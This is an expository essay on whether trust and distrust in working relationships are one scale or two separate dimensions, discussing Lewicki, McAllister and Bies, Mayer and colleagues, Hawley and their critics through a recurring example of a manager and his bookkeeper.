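# Trust and distrust as separate, coexisting dimensions in working relationships

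## What trust, low trust and distrust mean at work

In the study of organisations, trust is an attitude that lets one person depend on another without a guarantee. Distrust is wariness toward someone whom one expects to behave badly. Both affect how people delegate, share information and supervise at work, but researchers disagree about how the two are related. Many treat them as opposite ends of one scale, so that any gain in trust is a loss of distrust. In 1998 the management scholars Roy Lewicki, Daniel McAllister and Robert Bies proposed instead that trust and distrust are separate dimensions, each running from low to high, so that a manager can trust and distrust the same colleague at once. Their critics reply that one scale is enough if it is applied separately to each kind of work. The disagreement matters for deciding what to delegate to someone and how much of their work to check,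 choices people now face with AI systems as well as with employees.

Researchers have studied distrust far less than trust. In *Revisiting the Foundations of Organizational Distrust*, Guo, Lumineau and Lewicki (2017) searched fifteen major management journals from 1960 to 2013 and found 68 papers on the subject, which defined distrust in many different ways.

The manager of a small firm signs the tax return on the strength of his bookkeeper's accounts, without checking the ledgers himself. He trusts her accounts. He has never heard her speak in public, so he has no view on whether she would be good at it. He also doubts her sales forecasts, which could mean either low trust or distrust. Suppose she has never learned forecasting and he thinks her figures are little better than guesses. He gives them little weight but expects no harm from her, and this is low trust. Suppose instead that her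 bonus depends on projected sales and he expects her to inflate the numbers. This is distrust, because he has a definite expectation of bad conduct. He ignores the forecasts in both cases, so an observer could not tell which attitude he held. A training course might cure the low trust, but it would not reduce the distrust and might make the inflation harder to spot.

### Two definitions of trust

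Mayer, Davis and Schoorman (1995), in *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust*, define trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions. This willingness rests on an expectation that the other party will do something that matters to the person trusting, and it holds whether or not that person can monitor or control them. Trust in this sense is a readiness to take a risk, which is separate from actually taking it. A manager who has someone else prepare the accounts, for example, is vulnerable because he could be fined for an error in them.

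The definition excludes some things that look like trust. An employee may cooperate with a colleague only because a powerful boss would punish the colleague for any betrayal. Mayer and colleagues do not count this as trust, because the threat removes most of the risk. They do not count predictability either. When a superior always punishes people who bring bad news, his staff can predict his reaction, and this makes them less willing to bring him any.

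Lewicki, McAllister and Bies define trust as confident positive expectations of another's conduct, and distrust as confident negative expectations. Mayer and colleagues define trust as a willingness to be vulnerable, based on an expectation of what the other person will do. The two definitions of trust usually agree, but someone can have the expectation without the willingness. A manager might be quite confident that the bookkeeper would handle a large cash transfer correctly and still be unwilling to let her do it alone, because the loss would ruin the firm if he were wrong. Someone can also be willing without much expectation, which philosophers call therapeutic trust. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust* gives the example of parents who leave teenagers in charge of the house or the car, believing that they may well abuse the trust but hoping to make them more responsible.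 Neither definition fits this case comfortably, since both involve an expectation.

The definition of trust matters to the dispute over whether trust and distrust are separate dimensions. If trust is willingness to be vulnerable, it can go no lower than complete unwillingness. A manager may be equally unwilling to act on the forecasts of an untrained bookkeeper and those of a dishonest one. If trust is defined by expectations, distrust can be more than a lack of trust, because people can expect harm as well as good. The definition does not settle how many dimensions there are, since Lewicki, Tomlinson and Gillespie (2006), in *Models of Interpersonal Trust Development*, report that researchers who assume a single scale have defined trust in both ways.

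What makes someone willing to be vulnerable? Mayer and colleagues name three perceived qualities of the person trusted, and add the truster's own general propensity to trust, which does most of the work before there is any information about the other. The three qualities are these:

- Ability is the set of skills that lets someone have influence within a specific domain. A person may be excellent at technical analysis and poor with people, so that a firm would give her the analysis and keep her away from an important customer.
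- Benevolence is the extent to which the truster believes that the other wants to do him good, apart from any selfish profit motive. The example in the paper is a mentor who helps a protégé without having to and without reward.
- Integrity is the perception that the other holds to principles which the truster finds acceptable. Consistency alone is insufficient, because someone devoted to profit at any cost is consistent too.

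The qualities can vary independently, and each is a matter of degree. Mayer and colleagues describe a manager who deals dishonestly with other people but is strongly attached to one employee and repeatedly finds resources for her at others' expense. She has good evidence of his benevolence and may trust him, but she may also wonder when he will deal dishonestly with her. Mayer and colleagues say that whether she trusts him depends partly on how trusting she is by nature. They also propose that integrity matters most early in a relationship, when the truster can learn about it from third parties, and that benevolence matters more as the two people get to know each other. They derived these propositions from earlier literature and did not test them.

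In the bookkeeper's case, the untrained forecaster lacks ability and the one who inflates her figures lacks integrity. This difference does not neatly separate low trust from distrust, because a lack of ability can also lead people to expect harm. Mayer and colleagues point out that a well-meaning mentor who lacks ability can damage a protégé's career. A manager could also be quite certain that a clumsy forecast will lead the firm to overstock. Guo and colleagues suggest that researchers could measure distrust on three qualities of its own: incompetence, malevolence and lack of integrity. Researchers differ on whether confidently expecting unintended harm counts as distrust, and the answer will matter for any worker, human or otherwise, that fails without meaning to.

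### Trust to do what?

We can't say whether a manager trusts a bookkeeper without saying what for. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust* distinguishes three-place trust, in which A trusts B to do X, from two-place trust, in which A simply trusts B. For example, someone may trust a neighbour to water the plants but not to look after their daughter. Some philosophers replace X with a whole area of conduct, so that A trusts B in domain D. A domain, in this sense, is a kind of task or conduct for which one can trust or distrust a person separately, as the manager does with accounts and forecasts.

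Most philosophers take the three-place form as basic and think general trust in a person is built up from particular cases. Paul Faulkner disagrees, arguing that two-place trust must come first because an infant trusts its mother without any thought of a task. Jacopo Domenicucci and Richard Holton also disagree. They compare trust with love and friendship, which hardly anyone analyses as loving a person *for* some particular thing. Defenders of the three-place form can reply that trust differs from love in this respect. This reply has some force at work, because jobs are divided into tasks. But people also form overall attitudes to colleagues, and these presumably influence their answers to a questionnaire item about whether they trust their supervisor, with no task named.

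Distrust, like trust, can be limited to particular tasks. A manager can distrust a bookkeeper's honesty in forecasting while trusting her to reconcile the bank statements. Nobody in the debate denies this, but they disagree about what it shows about how trust and distrust are related.

### Three models of the relationship

In their review, Guo and colleagues sort the research into three models. Lewicki, who co-wrote the review, also helped develop the two-dimension view it favours, but the classification is useful whether or not one accepts that view.

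The first model puts trust and distrust on one scale, so a lack of trust is distrust and high trust is low distrust. Most dictionaries define distrust this way, and so did the sociologist Bernard Barber, whose definition of distrust differed from his definition of trust only by the word "not". Psychologists who studied trust as a personality trait treated low trust scores as high distrust scores. The middle of the scale has no definite meaning.

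The second model keeps the single scale but puts a neutral state in the middle. Distrust is an active expectation that the other party will act against one's welfare or security, so someone can lose trust without becoming distrustful. Lynne Zucker held that a broken expectation first causes confusion and disrupts trust, but does not by itself create distrust. Similarly, a firm that no longer has grounds to distrust a supplier might still feel only neutral towards it. Some researchers call the state in between suspicion. A suspicious person is unsure whether a message is true, and so neither accepts it outright nor dismisses it.

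The third model puts trust and distrust on separate scales, each running from low to high. Trust concerns things hoped for, and distrust concerns things feared. The two may be negatively correlated, but they can have different causes and effects. Guo and colleagues find the same idea in the sociologist Niklas Luhmann, who wrote in 1979 that trust and distrust can increase together. Guo and colleagues also describe the first two models as having a single judgement, trust *or* distrust, and the third as having two judgements that a person can make at the same time.

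The manager's attitudes to the bookkeeper fall in different places on each model.

| Manager's attitude | One scale, no neutral state | One scale, neutral middle | Two scales |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relies on her accounts | Trust end | Trust end | High trust, low distrust |
| Thinks her forecasts are guesses | Toward the distrust end | Near the middle | Low trust, low distrust |
| Expects her to inflate forecasts | Distrust end | Distrust end | Low trust, high distrust |
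| Has no view of her public speaking | Distrust end, or off the scale | Middle | Low trust, low distrust |

The first model fits the last row poorly. If the absence of trust is distrust, the manager distrusts the bookkeeper as a public speaker merely because he has never heard her speak. By the same reasoning, he distrusts nearly everyone on nearly every task. A defender can reasonably reply that the scale applies only once a person has formed some judgement, but must then accept that not trusting someone is different from distrusting them.

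Both other models handle ignorance better, but each misses a distinction. A neutral midpoint gives the same reading to a manager who knows nothing and to one who has plenty of good and bad evidence that balances out. The model with two scales can separate these two managers, since the second may be high on both. But it cannot separate the manager who has no view of her speaking from the manager who has read ten of her forecasts and found them empty but harmless. Lewicki and colleagues say that trust and distrust both begin low when someone has no information about the other, and the manager who has read the forecasts is also low on both. Telling these two apart would require recording how much each manager knows as well as what he expects.

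If trust is just the opposite of distrust, then whatever builds trust also removes distrust, and a firm needs only one kind of remedy for a damaged relationship. Guo and colleagues argue that if the two have different sources, efforts to restore low trust may leave distrust unchanged.

### Two philosophical accounts of the middle ground

In *Trust, Distrust, and in Between*, Ullmann-Margalit (2001) points out that "I do not trust you" can mean either that I distrust you or that I neither trust nor distrust you. There is also an asymmetry between not trusting and not distrusting, which helps to explain why there is a gap between trust and distrust. Both attitudes need reasons, and sometimes a person lacks sufficient reasons for either and remains suspended between them.

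People at work cannot always remain undecided between trust and distrust. If the firm needs someone to address a trade conference on Thursday, the manager must decide whether to trust the bookkeeper to do it, even with no evidence. Ullmann-Margalit thinks such cases require a presumption, a default of trust or distrust that later evidence can overturn. She questions the assumption, which some writers almost take for granted, that distrust is the safer default. *As if trust* (MacKenzie and Moore, 2024) gives an everyday example. Albert has a leaking roof in rainy northern England, and his roofer wants part of the price, thousands of pounds, in advance. The online reviews are mixed. Albert has few reasons to trust the roofer and does not actively distrust him, but he cannot leave the roof leaking while he looks for better evidence.

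Guo and colleagues place Ullmann-Margalit in the second model, which includes a neutral state. This fits her view that trust and distrust exclude each other, at least in the same domain and about the same matter. The later dispute over domains is partly about how much she concedes to the two-dimension view with that qualification.

Katherine Hawley drew the middle ground differently in "Trust, Distrust and Commitment" (2014). She argues that distrust is more than not relying on someone, where relying on someone to do something means acting on the supposition that she will do it. The University of St Andrews' *Prof. Katherine Hawley on Trust, Distrust, and Commitment* gives the example of friends who do not buy you champagne five days a week. Nobody relies on friends for that, but it would be odd to say you distrust them over it, because, on her account, they have no commitment to do it. You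 trust a colleague with a task if you think she is committed to it and rely on her to keep that commitment, and you distrust her if you think she is committed but do not rely on her to follow through.

Her test case is a colleague who misjudges quantities and always brings too much lunch to work, and you eat what is left over. You rely on him, but you do not trust him to feed you, because he has made no commitment to do so. If he brings a smaller lunch one day, you may be disappointed, but you have no reason to feel betrayed. In another version, the two of you eat together regularly, he tells you what he plans to bring tomorrow, and you say how much you look forward to it. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts the case, once this exchange amounts to a commitment, it is appropriate for you to feel betrayed and for him to apologize if he brings too little. If you start bringing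 your own sandwich because you doubt his word, that is a sign of distrust, whereas if he had made no commitment, you would merely have stopped relying on him.

Hawley's account seems right about lunch, but it fits less well when one expects a colleague to do harm. Hawley imagines two armed strangers who meet in a lawless desert in the Wild West, where nobody has made a commitment to spare anyone. However sure one of them is that the other will shoot, she says, it is inappropriate to speak of trust or distrust. Lewicki, McAllister and Bies would count this as distrust, which they define as a confident negative expectation of another's conduct. An office version would be a rival who never undertook to leave your ideas alone and who you expect will steal them. Hawley could reply that the rival has a commitment anyway, because on her broad view a commitment can be implicit, come with a role or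 even be unwelcome. Most jobs presumably carry a commitment not to steal from colleagues. But this reply makes her account hard to refute, since any apparent case of distrust without a commitment can be explained by saying that there was an unspoken one.

The second half of Hawley's definition of distrust, the lack of reliance, has a more technical problem. *Commitment in cases of trust and distrust*, a reply to Hawley, describes Ethel, who needs someone to water her plants. Alice promises to do it. Then Alistair offers too, and Ethel turns Alice down because she thinks Alistair needs a reason to leave the house. Ethel believes that Alice made a commitment and doesn't rely on her, so by Hawley's definition she distrusts Alice, but she plainly doesn't. The proposed fix is to count a lack of reliance as distrust only if it comes from reservations about whether the person can be relied upon.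 A matching change lets Ethel trust Alice without calling on her, provided she believes that Alice would come through if asked. Kelsall goes further and develops a commitment account of trust without reliance. The change to the definition of distrust seems sound, and it also brings Hawley closer to the management definition, because a reservation of this kind is a negative expectation, though a milder one.

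On Hawley's account, the manager trusts the bookkeeper with the accounts and neither trusts nor distrusts her with public speaking, which she never agreed to do. Whether he trusts her with the forecasts depends on what she committed to. If she undertook to deliver accurate figures, he distrusts her even when her only fault is lack of training. If she undertook to give her honest best estimate, he may trust an untrained bookkeeper to do so, while thinking the estimate worthless, and distrust only one who inflates the figures. Either way, he cannot both trust and distrust her to meet the same commitment, since he would have to both rely on her and not rely on her. Expectations need not exclude each other in this way, because a manager can confidently expect both some good and some harm from the same piece of work. Lewicki, McAllister and Bies built their model on this possibility.

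## The model with two separate dimensions

Early experiments on trust used games such as the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two players each choose, without conferring, whether to cooperate or compete. According to the 2006 review by Lewicki and colleagues, researchers read cooperation as trust and competition as distrust. A player makes only one move at a time, so this method could not detect both attitudes at once. Roy Lewicki had trained under Morton Deutsch, who ran some of these experiments, but came to think they covered too narrow a kind of relationship. In *Trust dynamics and repair*, a 2017 interview with Nicole Gillespie, he says that almost all earlier theory treated trust as a one-off market transaction, such as a sale. That theory did little to explain trust between people who deal with each other for years.

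Lewicki worked out an alternative with Daniel McAllister and Robert Bies over four or five months of a sabbatical. Bies, who had been writing about revenge, argued most strongly that distrust is more than the low end of trust. *Trust and distrust* (Lewicki, McAllister and Bies, 1998) presented the result as a theoretical framework. One reviewer thought the fundamental premise was wrong and the model a house of cards. Lewicki recalls that nobody had data at the time to argue either side, so the case for the model rested on reasoning and examples.

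### From many facets to two dimensions

The argument begins with the variety of things colleagues do together. Lewicki and his co-authors use "facet" for a component of one person's experience with another in a particular context, and "bandwidth" for the range of contexts a relationship covers. Facets correspond roughly to domains. A passenger's relationship with a ticket clerk has one facet. The manager deals with his bookkeeper over the accounts, the sales forecasts, the office budget and the training of a junior clerk, so their relationship has a fairly broad bandwidth.

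The next premise is that people learn about each facet separately. Three years of correct accounts give the manager reasons to trust the bookkeeper's accounts. A forecast that she inflated just before her bonus gives him a reason to distrust her forecasts, but her accounts are still correct. Reasons of both kinds therefore build up over time, and a long relationship may contain many of each. Lewicki and colleagues say in their review that "to do what?" is the proper answer when someone asks whether you trust a colleague.

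Hardly anyone would reject these two premises, but they do not establish that trust and distrust are separate dimensions. The manager could have one scale for each facet, with the accounts near the top of theirs and the forecasts near the bottom. Schoorman, Mayer and Davis made essentially this reply in 2007. The two-dimension view also requires that people can separate positive and negative evaluations, so that one can rise without the other falling. If so, the manager can strongly expect both good and harm even within a single facet, and no single scale can record both expectations.

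The two-dimension model differs from a single scale only in claiming that trust and distrust can both be high at the same time. Lumineau (2017), in a study of contracts between firms, sees potential value in treating the two as separate but related constructs, where a lack of trust does not necessarily mean distrust. A single scale with a neutral middle also allows for a lack of trust without distrust, so a reader can accept that point without accepting the whole model.

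### How far the analogies go

In 1998, Lewicki and colleagues drew on research into ambivalence and coexisting positive and negative sentiments to support the premise about separate evaluations. People can like and dislike someone at the same time, or love and hate them, so perhaps they can also trust and distrust them.

Psychologists who study mood have often treated positive and negative affect as separate dimensions, because how enthusiastic someone has felt lately is only weakly related to how afraid they have felt. John Cacioppo and Gary Berntson proposed something similar about attitudes, arguing that people evaluate the good and the bad in a thing through partly separate processes. These processes often oppose each other but can also be active together. For example, someone offered a promotion in a distant city may be both strongly attracted to it and strongly put off.

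Frederick Herzberg's theory of job satisfaction has the same form. He held that the opposite of satisfaction is no satisfaction, and that dissatisfaction is separate and has different causes. Achievement and recognition make people satisfied, while bad supervision or poor working conditions make them dissatisfied. On this view, an employer who repairs the heating makes employees less dissatisfied without making them more satisfied. If trust and distrust are like this, a manager who removes the causes of distrust will not create trust by doing so.

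These analogies show that two words can sound like opposites without naming the two ends of one scale, so the dictionary meanings of trust and distrust don't refute the model. But some opposites do exclude each other (nobody is both tall and short by the same standard), and only evidence about trust itself can show which kind of pair trust and distrust are.

Trust also differs from liking. Liking and disliking are feelings, which can conflict without either being mistaken. In this model, trust and distrust are confident expectations about what someone will do, and expectations about the same act constrain each other. If the manager is 90% sure that a forecast is honest, he can be at most 10% sure that it is not. He can be confident both that the forecast will arrive on time and that it will be too high, but those expectations are about different things. The mood research has a similar complication,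 because someone can be happy and miserable in the same month without being both in the same minute. A questionnaire about a whole working relationship could likewise record high trust and high distrust in someone who never felt both at once.

Guo and colleagues, including Lewicki himself, later wrote that the original paper had concentrated on evidence that trust and distrust coexist, and had only partly explained how the two concepts are related.

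### Two ways to simplify the future

The model also draws on the sociologist Niklas Luhmann, who held that trust and distrust can increase together. He reasoned that other people could do far more things than anyone can plan for, and that trust and distrust both make this manageable. As Lewicki and colleagues explain it, trust lets someone stop considering the possibility of bad conduct, while distrust lets him treat bad conduct as likely and prepare for it. The manager who trusts the accounts but distrusts the forecasts signs the tax return without checking further, then cuts the forecasts by a fifth and asks the sales team for its own figures.

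A manager who neither trusts nor distrusts someone has no grounds to rule out bad conduct or to plan around it, so he has to keep both possibilities open. This is a good reason to separate low trust from distrust, since a manager can have low trust in someone without having concluded that they will behave badly.

It is less clear that Luhmann's idea supports two dimensions. In a later paper also titled *Trust and distrust*, Saunders, Dietz and Thornhill cite him for the view that trust and distrust are opposites that serve the same function, and point out that this would make them unlikely to coexist in one relationship. The reasoning seems right when there is only one uncertainty. If the manager has stopped considering that the bookkeeper might steal, he has no use for a plan to deal with theft. Trust and distrust can both be useful to him only if they deal with different uncertainties.

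According to Saunders and colleagues, Luhmann argued that distrust can support trust, because managers find it easier to see employees as trustworthy when the organisation builds distrust into impersonal procedures. For example, if a firm requires two signatures on every payment, whoever makes it, the rule guards against theft without singling out the bookkeeper. Her manager can then let her handle payments he would otherwise have kept to himself. Other researchers think such policies more often undermine trust.

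### The four cells

Dividing each dimension into low and high produces four combinations, which Lewicki, McAllister and Bies called cells. They listed the feelings and behaviour they expected at each level of trust and of distrust, and Saunders and colleagues set these out in detail. Combining the lists gives the following predictions.

| Cell | Expectations | Feelings | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
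| Low trust, low distrust | No firm reason to expect good or bad treatment | No hope or confidence, and no fear or cynicism | Passive and hesitant, with little monitoring |
| High trust, low distrust | Strong reasons to expect good treatment, few to expect bad | Hope, faith and confidence, without fear or cynicism | Assured, takes the initiative, monitors little |
| Low trust, high distrust | Several reasons to expect bad treatment, little sign of good | Fear, scepticism and cynicism, without hope | Hesitant, wary and watchful |
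| High trust, high distrust | Good treatment in some facets, bad in others | Hope and confidence together with fear and scepticism | Takes the initiative in some facets, stays vigilant in others |

Saunders and colleagues stress that "low" here means the feelings are absent rather than weak.

The first cell describes casual acquaintances who deal with each other at arm's length. In the third cell, where there is distrust and little trust, people avoid depending on each other. When they have to, they devote a lot of resources to preparing for brief encounters, to controls that limit and monitor the other person, and to looking for weaknesses the other could exploit. Lewicki, McAllister and Bies thought interdependence in such relationships was extremely difficult, if not impossible, to manage.

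Colleagues with high trust and low distrust in each other pursue joint objectives, take on new kinds of work together and talk more fully about the work they already share. This combination looks ideal, but Lewicki and his co-authors suspected in 1998 that researchers had overstated how common it is, and Lewicki thinks it has a particular danger. In *Trust dynamics and repair* he says that betrayal is so traumatic in these relationships because the victim did not see it coming and also loses face for having been naive. He recommends some suspicion and caution even in the healthiest relationship, meaning that people should keep revising their judgement of the other person. This is sensible advice, but it does not require distrust as he and his co-authors defined it, because someone can keep an open mind about a colleague without confidently expecting anything bad.

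A central claim of the two-dimension view is that some distrust can do good. Lewicki and colleagues cite several writers who think that high trust makes people blind to exploitation. They also cite Langfred's study of self-managing teams, which found that members who trusted each other highly could become reluctant to monitor one another, and that the team's performance could suffer if members also had a lot of individual autonomy. The study is good evidence that trust can be excessive, but it doesn't show whether the remedy is more distrust or just somewhat less trust. Someone who places trust and distrust on a single scale would recommend somewhat less trust.

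### High trust with high distrust

The two-dimension view makes its most distinctive prediction in the fourth cell. People in this cell have learned that they can rely on a colleague for some things but should be wary of him in others, so they develop the parts of the relationship that work and limit the rest. The manager might, for instance, give the bookkeeper the payroll as well as the accounts, but take the sales forecasts away from her or have somebody else recalculate them.

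Lewicki, McAllister and Bies argued in 1998 that high trust and high distrust of the same person can coexist for a long time. Earlier theories had assumed that people try to bring their attitudes to a person into line with one another, and so should eventually settle on trusting or distrusting him. Lewicki and colleagues used a term from physics, "quasi-stationary equilibrium", for a state that stays roughly steady while opposing forces act on it, as the water level in a bath does when the tap is running and the plug is out. On this view, a manager can both rely on the bookkeeper and watch her for years. However, Saunders and Thornhill found limited evidence of people who combined high trust with high distrust, and in later work Saunders and colleagues suggest that the sense of contradiction may be uncomfortable.

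Lewicki's favourite illustration is about his wife. He says in the interview that he trusts her to be a wonderful caretaker of their children but not to clean up his office, because she would throw out a research paper in progress that looks like a pile of rubbish. The 2006 review describes a spouse who is trusted with the children but not with an expensive sports car, having had little practice with a manual gearbox. These examples show that trust has limits. They are weaker evidence of high distrust, because nobody in them is afraid or cynical, and the expected harm comes from not knowing which papers matter or how to change gear. They also involve two separate tasks, so one scale for each task would be enough to describe them.

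A better example comes from Mancini's 1993 field study of political journalists in Italy, which Lewicki and colleagues describe. The journalists needed to build and keep trusting relationships with politicians to get information. They also somewhat distrusted these sources, so they verified what the politicians told them before publishing it. Here the trust and the distrust both seem to concern what the politician says.

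A journalist may expect a minister who knows exactly what happened in a closed meeting to tell her something true that she could not learn elsewhere, but also to slant it to suit himself. On a single scale of trust, she might rate him in the middle, along with a junior official who was not in the meeting and has no reason to lie. Yet she should pursue the minister and check his story with his rivals, while she has little reason to call the official. Separate ratings of trust and distrust would capture this difference. A critic can answer that she has judged the minister's knowledge and his candour separately, each on its own scale. That answer works, but it means dividing what looked like one domain whenever a hard case turns up.

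"Trust and Distrust: New Relationships and Realities" (1998) suggests that the fourth cell may be the most common state in working relationships with many facets. It gives no survey evidence for this, but simple arithmetic shows why it might be true. Suppose that each facet independently has a 10% chance of giving someone good reason for distrust. With ten facets, the chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. Colleagues who work together on ten different things will almost certainly have some reasons for trust as well, so most of them would hold a mixture of trust and distrust.

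The result depends, however, on how much distrust counts as high. If high distrust requires three distrusted facets out of ten, the same assumptions give a chance of only about 7%. Lewicki, McAllister and Bies have no agreed rule for combining facets into an overall level of trust or distrust, and the 2006 review leaves open whether people combine them at all. Without such a rule, the claim that most complex relationships are ambivalent could mean only that most people have some complaint about most of their colleagues. The facets may also not be independent, because a manager who catches his bookkeeper lying about forecasts may start to wonder about the accounts.

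### The locked box at the farm stand

Lewicki and his co-authors illustrate high trust with low distrust using an example from the psychologist Robyn Dawes and the economist Richard Thaler. A farmer in a rural community sells produce from a small stand in front of his house, with a cash box for payment. Nobody watches the stand, and customers are on their honour to pay. But the farmer has locked the box and bolted it to the stand, and he puts out only a little produce at a time. Lewicki and colleagues call the honour system an indication of trust and the precautions "appropriate measures of distrust".

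The farmer is an odd example of low distrust. If the lock, the bolt and the small stock are all measures of distrust, he seems to belong in the fourth cell with the journalists. He trusts people to pay for vegetables but distrusts them around an open box of money, so he limits the part of the relationship he is wary of and leaves the other part open. The authors may have meant that his distrust is slight compared with his trust. That is a natural reading of "low", but it conflicts with their own list of feelings and behaviour, in which low distrust is the absence of wariness.

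A better explanation is that the farmer does not distrust his customers, in the sense of confidently expecting them to behave badly. He may be nearly certain that any particular customer will pay and leave the box alone. But hundreds of people pass the stand, and if one in a thousand is a thief, that one can take everybody's money. Even that small a risk justifies a cheap lock. This explanation puts the farmer back in the cell where the authors placed him, but it requires giving up their description of the lock. It also shows that the example is about a crowd of mostly honest strangers, whereas the model concerns what one person thinks of another.

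### How relationships move between cells

The 1998 paper implies that relationships start with low trust and low distrust. Lewicki, Tomlinson and Gillespie add that prior information can shift the starting point. For example, a new bookkeeper may come with a glowing reference or a rumour about her last job. Her manager may also be trusting by temperament, or may warm to her because they come from the same town.

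After that, movement between the cells depends on experience, specifically on how often people deal with each other, for how long, and over how many kinds of problem. Two colleagues who have greeted each other in the lift every morning for ten years may still know nothing about each other's work. Two others who meet every day about the same narrow problem will know each other well, but only in that one area. Where people have a long and varied history, mostly good experiences lead to high trust with low distrust, and mostly bad ones lead to low trust with high distrust. A history with plenty of both leads to the fourth cell, where trust and distrust are both high.

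The model covers how trust and distrust grow in more detail than how either declines. Suppose the manager ends the bookkeeper's sales bonus and her next ten forecasts are accurate. These forecasts give him reason to trust her, but it is uncertain whether they also remove his distrust or leave it in place alongside the trust. He might think that she has become honest, or that she has temporarily lost her motive to cheat. In an interview, Lewicki says he expects repairing trust to take longer than building it, because the people involved now have to deal with distrust that was not there at the beginning. He adds that researchers still need to follow real relationships over long periods to find out whether apologies and other repairs work.

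## The objection that one scale for each domain is enough

Schoorman, Mayer and Davis, who in 1995 had defined trust as a willingness to be vulnerable, rejected the two-dimension model in 2007. They agree that people trust a colleague with some things and not with others, but they think their own model already explains this, because it makes trust depend partly on ability, which differs from one domain to another. A professor may be glad to write a paper with a colleague and still not want him to teach her class while she is away. She judges him separately as a researcher and as a teacher, and each judgement fits on a single scale from no trust to complete trust, so in their view distrust does not need a second dimension.

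Ability explains the professor's case well, but not the bookkeeper's, because the problem with her forecasts is a lack of honesty. In Mayer and colleagues' model, benevolence and integrity stay the same across domains, so it seems her manager should expect her to be as honest about forecasts as she is about accounts.

An example in McKnight and Chervany's *The Meanings of Trust* suggests how to repair the reply. A patient needs a competent doctor, and usually doesn't mind whether she treats him out of kindness or for the money. Her benevolence becomes important when he has a choice of treatments and she would earn more from one of them, because her motives only matter where her interests and his diverge. Similarly, the bookkeeper may be no more honest about accounts than about forecasts, but only the forecasts affect her bonus. One scale for each domain can therefore describe the manager's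 attitude, provided that each scale covers temptation as well as skill. He should be careful about what he infers from her high score on accounts, because he would have to lower it if the firm tied her bonus to reported profits.

### Dictionaries, mirrored models and reversed scales

Schoorman and colleagues also doubted that anyone had shown distrust to be different from trust, and pointed out that dictionaries define distrust as a lack of trust. In *While Trust is Cool and Collected, Distrust is Fiery and Frenzied*, McKnight and Chervany (2001) take distrust to mean both the absence of trust and something more, because Webster's defines the noun as the absence of trust but also gives suspicion and wariness as synonyms.

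A dictionary only records how people use a word, and people use "trust" and "distrust" loosely. For *The Meanings of Trust*, McKnight and Chervany reviewed sixty articles and books and found definitions of trust that ranged from a personality trait to a feature of social institutions. Thirty-six of the works gave definitions that fit more than one category. If researchers who choose their definitions deliberately vary this much, a one-line dictionary entry cannot establish how many dimensions there are.

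A better argument is that researchers have modelled the two concepts in closely matching ways. Schoorman and colleagues cited *Trust and distrust definitions* (McKnight and Chervany, 2001), which covers both. In a conference paper that year, McKnight and Chervany divided distrust into a general disposition, beliefs about institutions, beliefs about the other party, intentions and behaviour, each of which corresponds to part of their earlier model of trust. In both models, the beliefs about the other party concern competence, benevolence, integrity and predictability. McKnight and Chervany call their distrust definitions nearly the mirror image of their trust definitions. Schoorman and colleagues concluded that if the two are opposites, there is "little added value in treating them as separate constructs".

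However, two things can have opposite definitions and still need to be measured separately. Income is money coming into a firm and spending is money going out, and a firm needs to record both. A business that takes in £500,000 and spends £490,000 needs to be run differently from one that takes in £10,000 and spends nothing, even though they have the same surplus.

Opposites can share one scale, as hot and cold do on a thermometer. McKnight and Chervany are therefore mistaken when they argue that, because distrust is the opposite of trust, each can have its own high and low levels.

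McKnight and Chervany also separate trust and distrust by emotion, describing trust as calm and distrust as fearful, frustrated and sometimes vengeful. They define a person who distrusts someone as one who "believes and fears" that the other lacks good qualities, so their two models are not exact mirror images. But a single scale can have different feelings at its two ends, just as people shiver when they are cold and sweat when they are hot. The emotional difference is more useful for telling distrust from a mere lack of trust, because a manager may lack trust in an applicant he has never heard of but has no fear of him.

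Finally, Schoorman and colleagues noted that some studies had measured distrust by reversing a trust scale. Suppose employees rate their trust in a supervisor from 1 to 7, and the researcher subtracts each rating from 8 to get a distrust score. The two sets of scores then have a correlation of exactly −1, whatever the employees think. Schoorman and colleagues were right to discount such studies as evidence that distrust is a separate concept, but the studies are not evidence against it either. An employee who joined yesterday and one whose idea the supervisor stole may both rate their trust at 1, and both then get the maximum distrust score of 7. Only a questionnaire that asks about trust and distrust separately could find a difference between these two employees.

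### Three claims about coexistence

When researchers say that trust and distrust are separate or can coexist, they may be making any of three claims:

- (a) A person can trust a colleague in one domain and distrust him in another.
- (b) Within one domain, low trust is different from distrust.
- (c) Within one domain, a person can have high trust and high distrust in the same colleague at the same time.

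Lewicki and colleagues start from the claim that a person can trust someone in one domain and distrust them in another, and Schoorman and colleagues base their reply on the same claim. An example of this therefore doesn't show which side is right.

Other examples of coexistence are even less relevant to the dispute. McKnight and Chervany cite Ernest Gellner's observation that anarchy, in which most people distrust each other, leads a few of them to band together and trust one another. Any of the models can accommodate people who trust their own group and distrust everyone else. Guo and colleagues list three ways trust and distrust might coexist between two firms. One firm may trust the other's integrity but not its competence, its accountants may trust a partner whom its sales team distrusts, or it may start an alliance in distrust and come to trust the partner later. All three are realistic,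 but a critic could record them on single scales because the trust and the distrust are about different qualities, belong to different people or occur at different times.

Many philosophers accept (b) but reject (c). The philosopher Jason D'Cruz (2020) uses a distinction from logic to explain their position in a handbook chapter also called *Trust and Distrust*. He says that trust and distrust are contraries, not contradictories. Exactly one of two contradictories applies in every case, as each employee is either present or absent today. Two contraries can't both apply, but it's possible that neither does. For example, a wall can't be both red all over and green all over, but it might be white. D'Cruz neither trusts nor distrusts his colleagues with financial planning, but he doesn't think he could both trust and distrust them in the same domain.

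D'Cruz's position amounts to a single scale with a neutral middle. Evidence that low trust differs from distrust would count against Schoorman and colleagues, whose scale has no such middle, but it would support D'Cruz and Lewicki equally. Only (c) is specific to the two-dimension view.

### Employees with the same chance of success

An invented example helps test (b) and (c). A manager wants someone to take the quarterly figures to the firm's bank and answer questions about them. The meeting may go well (worth 1 to the firm), make no difference (0), or do harm by alarming the bank (−10). The manager estimates the chances of each outcome for four employees as follows.

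| Employee | Good | Neutral | Harmful | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.80 | 0.18 | 0.02 | 0.6 |
| B | 0.80 | 0.02 | 0.18 | −1.0 |
| C | 0.10 | 0.88 | 0.02 | −0.1 |
| D | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.88 | −8.7 |

The expected value is the average result the firm would get if it repeated the meeting many times. For A it is 0.80 × 1 − 0.02 × 10 = 0.6, and for B it is 0.80 × 1 − 0.18 × 10 = −1.0. If cancelling the meeting is worth 0, the manager should send A but not B, although they are equally likely to do well.

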